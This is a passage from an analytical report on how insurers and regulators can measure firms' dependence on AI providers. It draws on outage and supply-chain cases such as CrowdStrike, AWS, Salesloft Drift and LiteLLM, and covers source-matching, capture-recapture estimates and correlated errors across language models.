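Most of that work would be duplication. Each supplier could instead describe its product once. If the 5,000 companies use 400 AI products between them, and each description takes ten hours, the suppliers would spend 4,000 hours. Each company might then need two hours to list its products and estimate what an hour without them would cost. The total would be 14,000 hours, or $1.05 million, about a fourteenth of the original cost. The saving depends on suppliers' cooperation, which regulators or large buyers might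 have to require.

Existing procedures can reduce the cost further. The NAIC tool is meant to supplement examinations that state regulators already carry out, so it doesn't need a new inspection system. In Europe, a financial firm that has filed its register has already done the hardest part, listing its suppliers under consistent names.

It is harder to say whether the information is worth even $1 million. The European register has led to at least one decision, the choice of 19 suppliers to oversee. An adoption survey couldn't have supported that decision because it doesn't name suppliers. But nobody has yet shown that this oversight has prevented or reduced a loss. A sensible way to limit the risk of waste would be to start with companies whose failure would affect many others, and to drop any field that no supervisor or insurer has used after two years.

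An insurer covering European financial firms needn't wait for any of this. It has no general right to see what a bank files with its supervisor, but it could require the bank to share its own copy of the parts on suppliers and critical functions as a condition of cover. It could then ask the bank to mark which of the listed services would stop working without an AI model.

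## Failures as tests of what was known

A bank could wrongly tell its insurer that a service doesn't need AI, and neither would have a reason to notice the mistake until the model behind the service failed. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that firms in one sector can share a dependency that none of them can see on its own. If the shared supplier fails, those firms stop work at the same time, and an insurer can compare the firms that stopped with those it had listed as dependent on that supplier.

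Suppose an insurer with 1,000 policyholders has recorded 100 of them as dependent on provider P1. P1's model goes down for six hours, and the insurer asks all 1,000 what happened. Seventy lost work, and 50 of those had been recorded as dependent, so the record covered 71% of the affected policyholders. The 20 it missed probably include firms like B, which gets its chatbot from a supplier. The insurer can also ask why the other 50 recorded firms lost nothing. Some will have switched to a fallback, as firm D does, and others may have stopped using P1 months ago.

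This works only if the insurer saved a copy of its list before the failure and also questions policyholders who aren't on it. If it asked only the 100 on the list, it would miss the other 20.

No insurer appears to have published such a comparison for an AI failure. The public evidence on six events since 2024 is much rougher:

| Event | Best public count | Basis of the count | Time until the count | Field that would have shown the exposure |
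|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 124 of 499 large US companies; 759 of 2,232 US hospitals | Monitoring and modeling; internet scans | 5 days; 1 year | Product, operating system, automatic updates |
| AWS outage, October 2025 | Nearly 70,000 organizations | A catastrophe model | 3 days | Host and region |
| Claude outage, August 2026 | About 1,500 complaints in two countries | Reports from users | Same day | Provider, fallback |
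| Salesloft Drift theft, August 2025 | More than 700 organizations | Google's investigation | 18 days after the thefts began | Integrations, permissions |
| LiteLLM compromise, March 2026 | None, only projections | Download rates | No count | Library version, automatic updates |
| Withdrawal of two Claude models, June 2026 | None | None | No count | Exact model, fallback |

### The CrowdStrike update

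On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on company computers. Windows machines that installed it crashed. CrowdStrike had a fix within about an hour, but someone had to repair each machine by hand. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

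The simplest exposure record would have been a list of CrowdStrike's customers. According to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), the company had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. But Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) finds that only 124 of the 499 companies it examined, all but Microsoft, were disrupted. An insurer that relied on the customer list would have expected about 300 disrupted companies, more than twice as many.

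Every airline in the group had trouble, while software companies had much less, partly because their cloud machines mostly run Linux and the update crashed only Windows. A product field would have identified the customers, and an operating system field would have ruled out many of those that were safe. The permissions field also matters because, as Guy Carpenter stresses, few vendors have such deep access to the operating system, so most faulty updates can't crash a whole computer.

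A customer list can also leave out companies that a failure affects indirectly. S&P Global reports that CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that CyberCube classes as single points of failure, meaning that when they stop, their own customers stop too. Parametrix did not try to quantify those knock-on losses.

Even a direct count of disrupted companies needs a baseline. Parametrix monitors the status reports of about 6,000 technology companies, and 700 of them reported an interruption that day. About 300 do so on a normal workday, so the update probably caused around 400 of the interruptions.

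#### The hospitals

The most careful count, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), covers hospitals. It exists only because the researchers were already running a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks, which checked every few hours whether hospitals' internet services responded. One kind of scan looked for a drop in the number of responding machines at a hospital's internet addresses, and the other tested the interfaces through which outside software reads patient records.

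They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Only 93 of those showed up in both scans. The address scan alone would have missed 206 hospitals, and the records scan alone would have missed 460. The disruption was still clear in the records scan, which found 128 failures that day, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks.

Like other observation from outside, the scans couldn't show whether a hospital whose records interface stopped responding had a working fallback inside the building. Services in the cloud or behind firewalls were also harder to measure, and the sample was largely limited to hospitals that use one brand of records software. The researchers had to work out by hand what each of 1,098 failed services did. They linked 239 to patient care, but more than half of the total were either irrelevant, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.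 An insurer whose database recorded the business function of each service would have had most of that work done in advance. The results appeared exactly a year after the outage.

#### Why the loss estimates differ

Insurers couldn't wait a year, and within two weeks they had at least five estimates. Day (2024) describes one of them, from the cyber insurer Coalition, in *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under*.

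| Modeler | Kind of loss | Whose loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Economic | Fortune 500 except Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| Parametrix | Insured | The same | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | Economic | Not specified in Guy Carpenter's comparison | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured | Standalone cyber policies worldwide | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
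| Guy Carpenter | Insured | Cyber policies worldwide | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Coalition | Insured | US cyber policyholders | Up to $960 million; under $300 million on kinder assumptions |

Much of the spread comes from whether an estimate measures economic losses, which are what companies lose, or insured losses, which are what their policies pay. Parametrix assumed that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the total, because large companies have high deductibles and limits that are low for an outage of this size. The estimates also cover different companies. Excluding CrowdStrike's own insurance lowers CyberCube's range to between $372 million and $1.4 billion.

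Whether an outage leads to an insurance claim also depends on policy terms. Cyber policies typically cover an interruption only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. Tully and colleagues found a median downtime of 5.1 hours among the 52 health organizations whose records interfaces failed. An outage of that length would have outlasted a four-hour wait but not an eight-hour one. Some insurers also covered accidental failures, while others covered only attacks.

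Guidewire Cyence's highest estimate of the economic loss is $3 billion, while Parametrix estimated $5.4 billion for 499 companies alone, and differences in definition don't obviously explain the gap. Parametrix's figure comes to about $44 million for each disrupted company. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives average losses ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. If those averages were too high, the total would be too, and outsiders had no easy way to check them.

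None of the modelers seems to have started from a list of affected policyholders. Guy Carpenter took simulated events from the catalogs of cyber modeling firms, picked those most like the CrowdStrike outage, and adjusted them for CrowdStrike's market share and the versions of Windows involved. CyberCube used its industry-wide exposure database and called its result provisional because many computers were still down. These are reasonable ways to produce an estimate within days, but market share gives only the expected number of victims, and an insurer that covers many airlines could have far higher losses than average.

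The slower check is to add up the losses insurers report. Artemis reported that PCS, a firm that compiles industry losses, would do this for the CrowdStrike outage. Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reported that people in the industry called the outage's financial impact negligible. That fits the low estimates better than the high ones, though it is an impression rather than a total of reported losses.

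### Outages at a host and at model providers

On October 20, 2025, a failure in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) took many unrelated services offline. The disruption came in three distinct periods over about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Users lost access to ChatGPT and Perplexity as well as Snapchat and Venmo, as SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports.

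Like the invented firms A and C, a company that used ChatGPT and another that used Perplexity shared a host but not a provider. Recording only one host for each provider might not have revealed this. Microsoft's Azure also hosts OpenAI's models, so an analyst who had recorded only Azure would have thought ChatGPT's users were safe from an AWS failure.

CyberCube (2025) estimated within three days that the outage had affected more than 2,000 large organizations and nearly 70,000 in total. The figure came from its portfolio model, so it is a prediction of who should have had trouble, and comparing it with the exposure data in the same model would be circular. CyberCube also noted effects on companies based in Europe, which it attributed to the outage region's critical role for AWS as a whole. A region field is therefore useful, but a company in another region isn't necessarily safe.

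The losses from the AWS outage show how much depends on an outage's duration. Parametrix estimated that it cost US companies $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at $38 million to $581 million, with about $40 million the most likely, according to Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025). Parametrix measured the worst phase at about 2 hours and 36 minutes. Cover for a failure at a supplier often has a waiting period of eight hours or more, as the Casualty Actuarial Society explains, so for most customers the worst hours would have passed before cover began.

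Failures at model providers are more frequent and leave even less evidence of who had to stop. On August 24, 2026, errors across several Claude models disrupted Anthropic's chatbot, API and coding agent. Kanchwala's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* cites just over 1,300 complaints to the website Downdetector in the United States and more than 180 in India, but about 38,000 of the businesses in Ramp's spending data were paying Anthropic two months later. Downdetector counts complaints from people, not failed API requests from software such as a payroll program. When several Claude services failed again on September 29, Anthropic confirmed a "partial outage" on its status page, according to Schoon (2026), in *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage [U]*. A status page can show when a failure happened, but it doesn't list the customers affected.

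#### Using outages to find out what AI is for

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) collects these status reports, along with archived pages and news, into a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers since January 2025. The registry includes 709 disruptions to developers' use of foundation models that lasted between one and 24 hours. Anthropic had 303 of these and OpenAI had 175, but OpenAI's lasted longer on average, so the two companies had similar total hours of disruption.

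Such counts partly depend on how providers report disruptions. The Chinese provider Moonshot filed 35 hourly tickets for a single outage, and Wu merged them into one. 95% of the status reports give no cause. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% originated at an upstream cloud company. The percentage could be very different for the rest, because a provider may be more willing to explain a failure that was someone else's fault.

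Wu then used the outages to test whether people who run automated trading bots on Ethereum, a public blockchain, depend on AI to program the bots, to trade or both. Ethereum's ledger records the release of each new bot and every trade a bot makes, so Wu could see whether an outage stopped either activity.

On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of operators releasing a new bot fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). It was still at 66% two days later, then rose to 123% on the third day. Existing bots kept trading, with one common kind of trade at 99% of its usual rate across all the providers' outage hours. Releases of contracts unrelated to trading didn't fall either, which makes a general internet problem a less likely cause.

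This settles which business function to enter in an exposure record, since these operators seem to need AI to write bots but not to run them. A count of their tokens couldn't have shown that. With the rebound included, releases over the four days were about 15% below normal, so some of the work was late rather than lost. An insurer that multiplied an hourly value by the length of the outage would overstate the loss.

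The ledger doesn't show which operators use AI or which ones switched providers, though, so the 0.67 is an average over some who may have stopped completely and others who never used AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) states that most application developers keep backups running with other providers, but Wu's result suggests that many bot programmers either had no backup or didn't use it in time. Those programmers were writing code with an assistant, however, and a company whose product calls a model automatically has more reason to prepare a fallback. An outage would be a good test of the claim about application developers, because a product with a working backup should keep responding while its main provider is down.

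### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used access tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. The damage came through the connections that customers had given Drift to their own records, and no model stopped working.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to CyberScoop. The thieves also searched the data for credentials to other systems, so a victim's exposure could extend well beyond its sales contacts.

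The count took some time. The thefts began by August 8. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft announced a security issue on August 20 and asked customers to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce, but did not say that anyone had already stolen tokens. Google issued its warning on August 26. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that the intruders had been inside Salesloft's development systems between March and June.

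Investigators initially saw thefts only from Salesforce, but Wiz reports that the thieves had also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through another Drift connection. Security advisers then told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. A company that had connected Drift only to its email might have concluded from the early notices that it was safe.

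The integrations and permissions fields would have shown this exposure, and a list of model providers would have been useless. Public documents would have helped only a little. Salesloft displayed the logos of some of its larger customers on its home page, but not what those customers had connected. The best record was each customer's own list of connected apps. An insurer that had collected those lists could have searched them for Drift on August 20, six days before Google's warning, and told its policyholders what to disconnect.

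The count of 700 "potentially affected" organizations also doesn't measure harm. It would give the same weight to an organization whose stolen records were worthless as to one that lost the keys to its cloud accounts. The permissions field would separate some of these cases, because it shows which records Drift could read.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets software reach hundreds of models through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of its library (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) that could steal passwords and keys from machines that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the incident.

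Nobody seems to have counted the victims, and accounts differ on how long the compromised versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* reports that the package library blocked them at 13:38, about three hours after they appeared. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* puts the end at 16:00, which is when LiteLLM says their deletion was complete.

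The difference matters because people estimated the damage from download counts. heise online cites about 3.4 million downloads of LiteLLM a day and considers projections of several hundred thousand affected systems realistic. If downloads were spread evenly over the day, there would have been about 94,000 in 40 minutes, 420,000 in three hours and 760,000 by 16:00. All three figures assume that every download fetched a malicious version, and many didn't. Automated tests also inflate download counts, so the number of affected organizations could be a small fraction of even the lowest figure.

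To identify the victims, a database would have needed to record the library's version and whether it updated automatically. LiteLLM reports that customers running its official packaged gateway were not affected, because that package fixes the version of each component. Of two companies with "LiteLLM" in their bills of materials, one could therefore have been affected and the other not. The bill of materials would also need to be from the right date, because a company that installed version 1.82.8 at 11:00 and replaced it that evening might never have listed it.

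Gateways deserve particular attention in an exposure database because they often provide the fallback. Firm D relies on one to switch from P1 to P2 during an outage. That gateway may also hold D's keys for both providers, so compromising it could expose both.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The order came in a letter to the company, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirms that the company withdrew the models.

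The order applied to foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. An analyst relying on a record of each customer's country would therefore have wrongly predicted that a company in Ohio with only American staff would keep access. To predict the outcome correctly, the analyst would have needed to know whether Anthropic could distinguish users by nationality, which is a fact about the provider rather than any deployer.

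The exact model was the most useful field because other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept working (Fortune, 2026). A list of Anthropic's customers would have overstated the exposure, as the CrowdStrike customer list did. Customers who had used the withdrawn models could switch to Opus, which was less capable, without signing a new contract. This fallback would not have helped in a complete outage at Anthropic.

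The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The order had lasted eighteen days, far longer than any waiting period in a normal cyber policy, but an insurer still might not have paid, since a policy may not cover a government order. There seems to be no public data on how many organizations had to switch, how long they took or how much worse their results were. Anthropic could at least see from its logs which accounts moved to another Claude model, but customers who left for a rival would simply stop appearing in them.

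### Dependencies that have not failed and losses nobody reported

Each of these events tested one dependency, and the results don't transfer easily to others. Parametrix found that health care companies suffered badly from the CrowdStrike update but were less exposed to outages at the big cloud companies. An insurer that ranked its policyholders by their CrowdStrike losses would have ranked hospitals too high for a cloud failure. The record of who depends on a host can't be checked against a real failure if the host has never had a serious outage.

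Short outages also test fallbacks only partly, because some companies wait them out without trying their plans to switch providers. None of these cases shows whether a rival provider could handle the traffic if thousands of companies moved to it for a week.

Companies whose fallbacks work may never appear in the evidence, because they have no reason to report. In a list of claims, they look like companies that never depended on the failed service. Small losses also go unrecorded. After the AWS outage, many organizations were likely to decide that a claim wasn't worth the paperwork, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*. If 5,000 policyholders each lost $3,000 and none claimed, the insurer's records would show zero instead of $15 million. The insurer wouldn't have to pay that money, but a longer failure could push the same companies past their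 waiting periods.

The most important gap is that none of the AI cases involved a model that kept answering but got worse. People notice immediately when computers crash or a model is withdrawn. If an update made a model approve slightly too many bad loans, lenders might take months to notice and might blame the economy, and there would be no single day on which to count those affected.

An insurer can learn a lot from ordinary outages. Wu's registry records about 32 disruptions a month lasting an hour or more at the 17 foundation-model companies. After one of them, the insurer could ask a few hundred policyholders, on and off its list, whether anything stopped, what they switched to and how long the switch took. Most would probably say nothing stopped, and the insurer should ask those of them on the list why.

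## Combining the sources and estimating what is missing

An insurer that questions its policyholders after an outage at P1 will have their answers and perhaps some suppliers' bills of materials, a few subprocessor lists and a market survey. These sources use different names for the same company, count different things and sometimes contradict one another. To get a single figure for its exposure to P1, the insurer has to combine the sources without counting any user twice, then estimate how many are missing from all of them.

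### Why the sources rank providers differently

Which AI companies do businesses depend on most? The answer changes with the source.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, October 2026 | Businesses that pay the company | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% |
| Annual reports, 2025 | Reports that name the vendor | Microsoft 98, Google 47, Amazon 42, OpenAI 38 |
| OpenRouter, late 2025 | Tokens | Open-weight models, about a third |
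| UK financial firms, 2024 | Reported relationships with model suppliers | Top three suppliers, 44% |
| Cen and colleagues' map | Relationships in news and press releases | 311 provision links for OpenAI |

The sources show that a few companies supply much of the market, but the leading companies differ between sources. Among businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI, about 79% pay Anthropic and 71% pay OpenAI. In the annual reports, Microsoft is far ahead and OpenAI is fourth.

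Some of that conflict is only apparent, because the two rankings can reflect the same dependence at different points in the supply chain. For example, a company that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud may name only Microsoft in its annual report. The sources also cover different companies, since many of the small businesses in Ramp's data publish no annual report. Ramp's data also leaves out AI built into other software.

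Most of the remaining differences come from the units the sources use. Suppose 60 firms use P1 and 40 use P2, and each spends $1,000 a month, except for one P2 customer that spends $500,000. P1 has 60% of the firms but only 10% of the spending. Counting tokens could give a third answer, because models differ in price. Counting press mentions could give a fourth, because the big customer gets into the news. All four could be accurate, but they measure different things, so their average would measure nothing. For an outage, the insurer wants each provider's share of the value at stake, which none of these sources measures. The share of firms is usually the best starting point because the insurer can multiply it by its own estimates of hourly loss.

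### Matching names and resolving conflicts

Before combining lists, the insurer has to identify which entries refer to the same company. A program can do much of this by fuzzy matching, which treats names with similar spellings as likely duplicates. Cen and colleagues removed duplicates from their map using fuzzy matching and common-sense corrections.

Matching names by spelling isn't enough, though. The 36 organizations in the initial search include DeepMind and Google AI, which have the same parent company but no word in common. They also include xAI, which is probably the same business as the SpaceXAI in Ramp's figures. A program that relied on spelling would keep each pair apart and might merge Delta Air Lines with Delta Dental. Legal entity identifiers, like those in the European register, prevent both mistakes if the database also links each entity to its parent. An analyst can then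 count all of Google's customers together for one question and keep DeepMind separate for another.

Products are harder to match than companies. Firm B may write "chat assistant" on its form, while its invoice shows the name of supplier S and S's bill of materials lists "HelpDesk 4.2". Someone has to link these three entries before the database can show the chain from B to HelpDesk to P1's model to the host that runs the model.

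Sources may also disagree about a link. Suppose P1 appears in S's subprocessor list from January and its bill of materials from March, but a news article in October reports that S has "chosen P2" for its chatbots. The article is the newest source, but it may describe a plan. The bill of materials is better evidence of a working connection, but it is seven months older. S might also be using both models. The insurer should ask S, and if S doesn't answer, keep both links with a probability for each, perhaps 60% for P1 and 40% for P2.

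A fixed ranking of sources for each field would settle the simpler conflicts. A provider's logs are a better source for the model's version than a bill of materials, and the customer's directory is better than either for permissions. B's staff are the best source for how long B could manage without HelpDesk.

Extra documents strengthen the evidence for a link only if they are independent. Cen and colleagues consider it helpful that several documents usually cover the same deal, but five articles that repeat one press release are only one piece of evidence. Suppose P1 and P2 start out equally likely, and two sources that are each right 80% of the time both name P1. The probability of P1 rises to 94% if the sources make their mistakes independently, but only to 80% if one copied the other.

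The database should attach each probability to the link that is uncertain. Suppose 500 policyholders use HelpDesk and each would lose $6,000 an hour without it, or $3 million in total. With a 60% chance that HelpDesk runs on P1, the expected exposure to P1 is $1.8 million an hour. If the database stores the 60% separately for each policyholder, instead of once on the link between HelpDesk and P1, a simulation will treat the 500 cases as independent and almost always give a total between $1.6 million and $2 million. But all 500 use the same product, so the true figure is either $3 million or zero (unless S uses both models).

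An insurer can check its probabilities by investigating a sample of links. About four in five of the links marked 80% should be correct.

### Estimating how many users are missing

Even a well-matched database contains only users that appear in at least one source. The capture-recapture method uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many users are missing from both. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

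Suppose one source finds 300 firms that use P1, another finds 200, and 120 firms are on both lists. Together they have found 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 firms. The first list contains 120 of the 200 firms on the second, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all P1's users, the total is 300 / 0.6 = 500. In general, with lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ firms and *m* firms on both, the estimate is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 300 × 200 / 120 = 500

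By this estimate, both sources missed 120 firms. The usual statistical margin of error is about 44 firms either way.

That margin is reassuring only if a firm's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. With AI, it usually does. Large companies are more likely to appear in the news, and also more likely to publish annual reports and answer detailed surveys. Here is an invented population of 1,000 users that produces exactly the same three numbers:

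| | Large firms | Small firms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of users | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| On the first list | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| On the second list | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| On both lists | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 200 | 800 | 500 |

The combined estimate is half the true number. Both lists contain most of the large firms, which creates a big overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. Estimating large and small firms separately gives 200 and 800, which is right. Real data won't divide so neatly, because firms differ in ways other than size. The estimate for small firms also depends on just 12 matches, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 400.

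A database that misses 620 of 1,000 users may still cover most of the value at stake. If a large firm would lose $20,000 an hour and a small one $200, the 380 firms found account for 93% of the total value. An insurer should therefore estimate completeness by both number and value.

Other problems push the estimate up. If the analyst fails to match 30 of the 120 firms because their names differ, the overlap falls to 90 and the estimate rises to 667. False entries also raise it. If 50 of the firms on the first list only tried P1 once, and none of them is on the second, the correct estimate would be 417, not 500. Lists that tend to exclude each other can raise it even more. Most firms buy from either the provider or a cloud reseller, so the two sellers' account lists might share only 20 firms, and the formula would then give 3,000 users.

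A third source helps because the analyst can compare the overlaps between each pair. If two sources overlap much more than expected from their overlaps with the third, they probably tend to include the same firms. But adding more lists doesn't help with firms that can't appear on any of them. For example, firm B will never appear on a list of P1's direct customers. To include B, the insurer has to estimate the number of HelpDesk's customers separately and follow the link from HelpDesk to P1.

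### Different providers, similar mistakes

Even if the database recorded every user, an insurer could be wrong to treat customers of P1 and P2 as separate risks. The customers may depend on the same host, as firms A and C did in the four-firm example. The two providers' models may also have learned from similar data or be built from the same earlier model, and so make the same mistakes while both services are working.

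This is the subject of *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published on November 23, 2026. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the researchers distinguish between concentration, in which many organizations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, and correlation, in which apparently separate systems fail in similar ways. They also sort risks into four zones:

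1. Limited, understandable losses, which existing insurance can in principle cover.
2. Losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once.
3. Errors that are hard to understand, where liability or the path to a decision is unclear.
4. Systemic losses whose causes and scale hardly anyone could determine in advance.

An exposure database is most useful in zone 2, where an analyst can name the shared provider and search for its users. Correlated mistakes are harder to search for because no company name connects the victims. According to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), the connection may become visible only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies.

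The research is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. The interviews are good evidence of what a large insurer worries about, but they can't establish how often separate systems fail together. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study doesn't measure the frequency or cost of systemic failures.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Firms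 that each choose the best model available may therefore have more errors in common than their list of suppliers suggests.

Shared errors can also reveal an undisclosed connection between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An insurer that finds a match like this should record a probable link and cite the test as evidence.

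They also simulated a job market in which each employer ranked real resumes with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants independently. Shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference, because all the employers used the same job description and some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job. But if the models had wrongly rejected the same group, all 20 employers could face similar discrimination claims despite using different models.

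How much does changing provider help? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they both accept a share equal to

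*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The correlation averaged 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families, when the researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Suppose two lenders use models that each approve 20% of bad loan applications. The formula then gives these results if both lenders receive the same applications:

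| The lenders' models | Correlation | Bad applications both approve |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 1 | 20% |
| Different models, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Fully independent | 0 | 4% |

Gorbett and colleagues call the benefit of pairing different families "largely illusory". In their data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they shared a family. But every pair in their comparison consists of two different models. Insurers often need to compare such pairs with two firms that use exactly the same model, and the table shows that using different models then has a large benefit. Counting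 the two lenders as independent would understate their joint errors by about half, and counting them as one risk would overstate them by more than double.

The same paper cites research by Kohli, who found that a panel of nine leading models had only about two votes' worth of independent information. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. The models tended to be confident in these shared mistakes. The test is weak evidence by itself, because it had few questions and some may be flawed, but its result is consistent with Kohli's.

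Even a small correlation between losses matters in a large portfolio. *Insurability of Correlated Ontological Failure*, a preprint on AI in health care, argues this for hospitals whose systems might fail in similar ways. If losses are independent, the uncertainty in the average loss per policyholder shrinks as the insurer adds policyholders, and at 10,000 it is 1% of the uncertainty for a single policyholder. If losses have a correlation of just 0.01, it never falls below about 10%. The preprint predicts such a correlation but doesn't measure it.

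An insurer can't use the 0.26 from Gorbett and colleagues in that calculation, because it comes from models that judged the same claims. A lender's model and a hospital's model receive completely different questions, so the correlation between the two firms' losses should be much lower. It will be higher among firms that use AI for the same job, so the business function field helps identify where correlated mistakes are most likely. For the most common jobs, an insurer could run the main models on the same few hundred test cases and record how often each pair makes the same error.

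### Are market shares and scenarios enough?

Building all of this is expensive. A cheaper option is for an insurer to multiply each provider's market share by the value of its own portfolio, then calculate the loss in a few scenarios, such as a two-day outage at the largest provider.

This works well for a portfolio that resembles the market. The earlier estimate from Ramp's figures, that about 2,240 of 5,000 policyholders pay Anthropic, would usually be right to within about 70 if the policyholders were a random sample of Ramp's businesses. It doesn't require anyone to fill in a form. The approach is also fast. Within two weeks of the CrowdStrike update, Guy Carpenter had used market share and simulated events to estimate the loss.

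Its supporters can add that exposure isn't the main source of uncertainty. An insurer may know to within 3% how many policyholders use P1, but not whether P1's next serious failure will last six hours or six days. Zurich Insurance Group's *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation* describes cyber risk, one of the threats that "resist traditional modeling", as perhaps the closest experience insurers have to AI. A longer list of customers won't provide a history of past failures or reveal an undiscovered weakness shared by models from different providers, but an analyst can write a scenario that includes such a weakness.

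Supporters of detailed records can reply that no insurer's portfolio is a random sample. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 dentists through their professional association, and they all use the same booking software. An estimate based on market share would be that 448 of them depend on Anthropic, but the true number could be zero or 1,000, depending on whether the software's maker chose Anthropic. The CrowdStrike update caused trouble at every airline that Parametrix examined and at far fewer software companies, so the market average would have misled an insurer that specialized in either.

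Names also let an insurer identify which policyholders to warn about a problem like Drift, and which firms have fallbacks that run on the same host. It can't do either with market shares. Zurich and the University of St. Gallen recommend that organizations map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, which isn't possible with market averages.

The two sides would therefore disagree about some decisions much more than others:

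| Decision | Do shares and scenarios suffice? | What detailed records add |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI accumulation deserves attention at all | Usually | Little |
| Setting capital aside for a major outage | Often, for a large and varied portfolio | A check for clusters of similar policyholders |
| Limiting total exposure to one provider | Only roughly | The policies that count toward the limit |
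| Buying reinsurance | For a first estimate | Evidence that may persuade the reinsurer to charge less |
| Accepting or pricing one policyholder | No | Its permissions, fallback and value at stake |
| Warning policyholders during an attack | No | Names of those connected to the affected product |
| Choosing which suppliers a regulator should oversee | For well-known providers | Hidden suppliers that many firms share |

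For any decision in the table, an insurer can ask whether better data might change it. Suppose it estimates from its scenarios that a two-day outage at P1 would cost it between $40 million and $60 million. If it can afford to lose $100 million, more detail about P1's users is unlikely to change what it does. If it can afford to lose only $50 million, the detail could determine whether it has to buy more reinsurance or stop selling some policies. The range has to allow for clusters like the dentists, though, or the insurer may think it is safe only because the estimate left them out.

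That favors using both methods on different parts of the portfolio. In the capture-recapture example, detailed records for the 380 known users would cover 93% of the value at stake in an outage. A rough estimate would be good enough for the 620 firms that nobody found, since all but eight of them are small. The same division would be much riskier for data theft, because a dentist who loses only $200 an hour during an AI outage may have given the AI access to 10,000 patients' records.

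## How fast exposure data go stale

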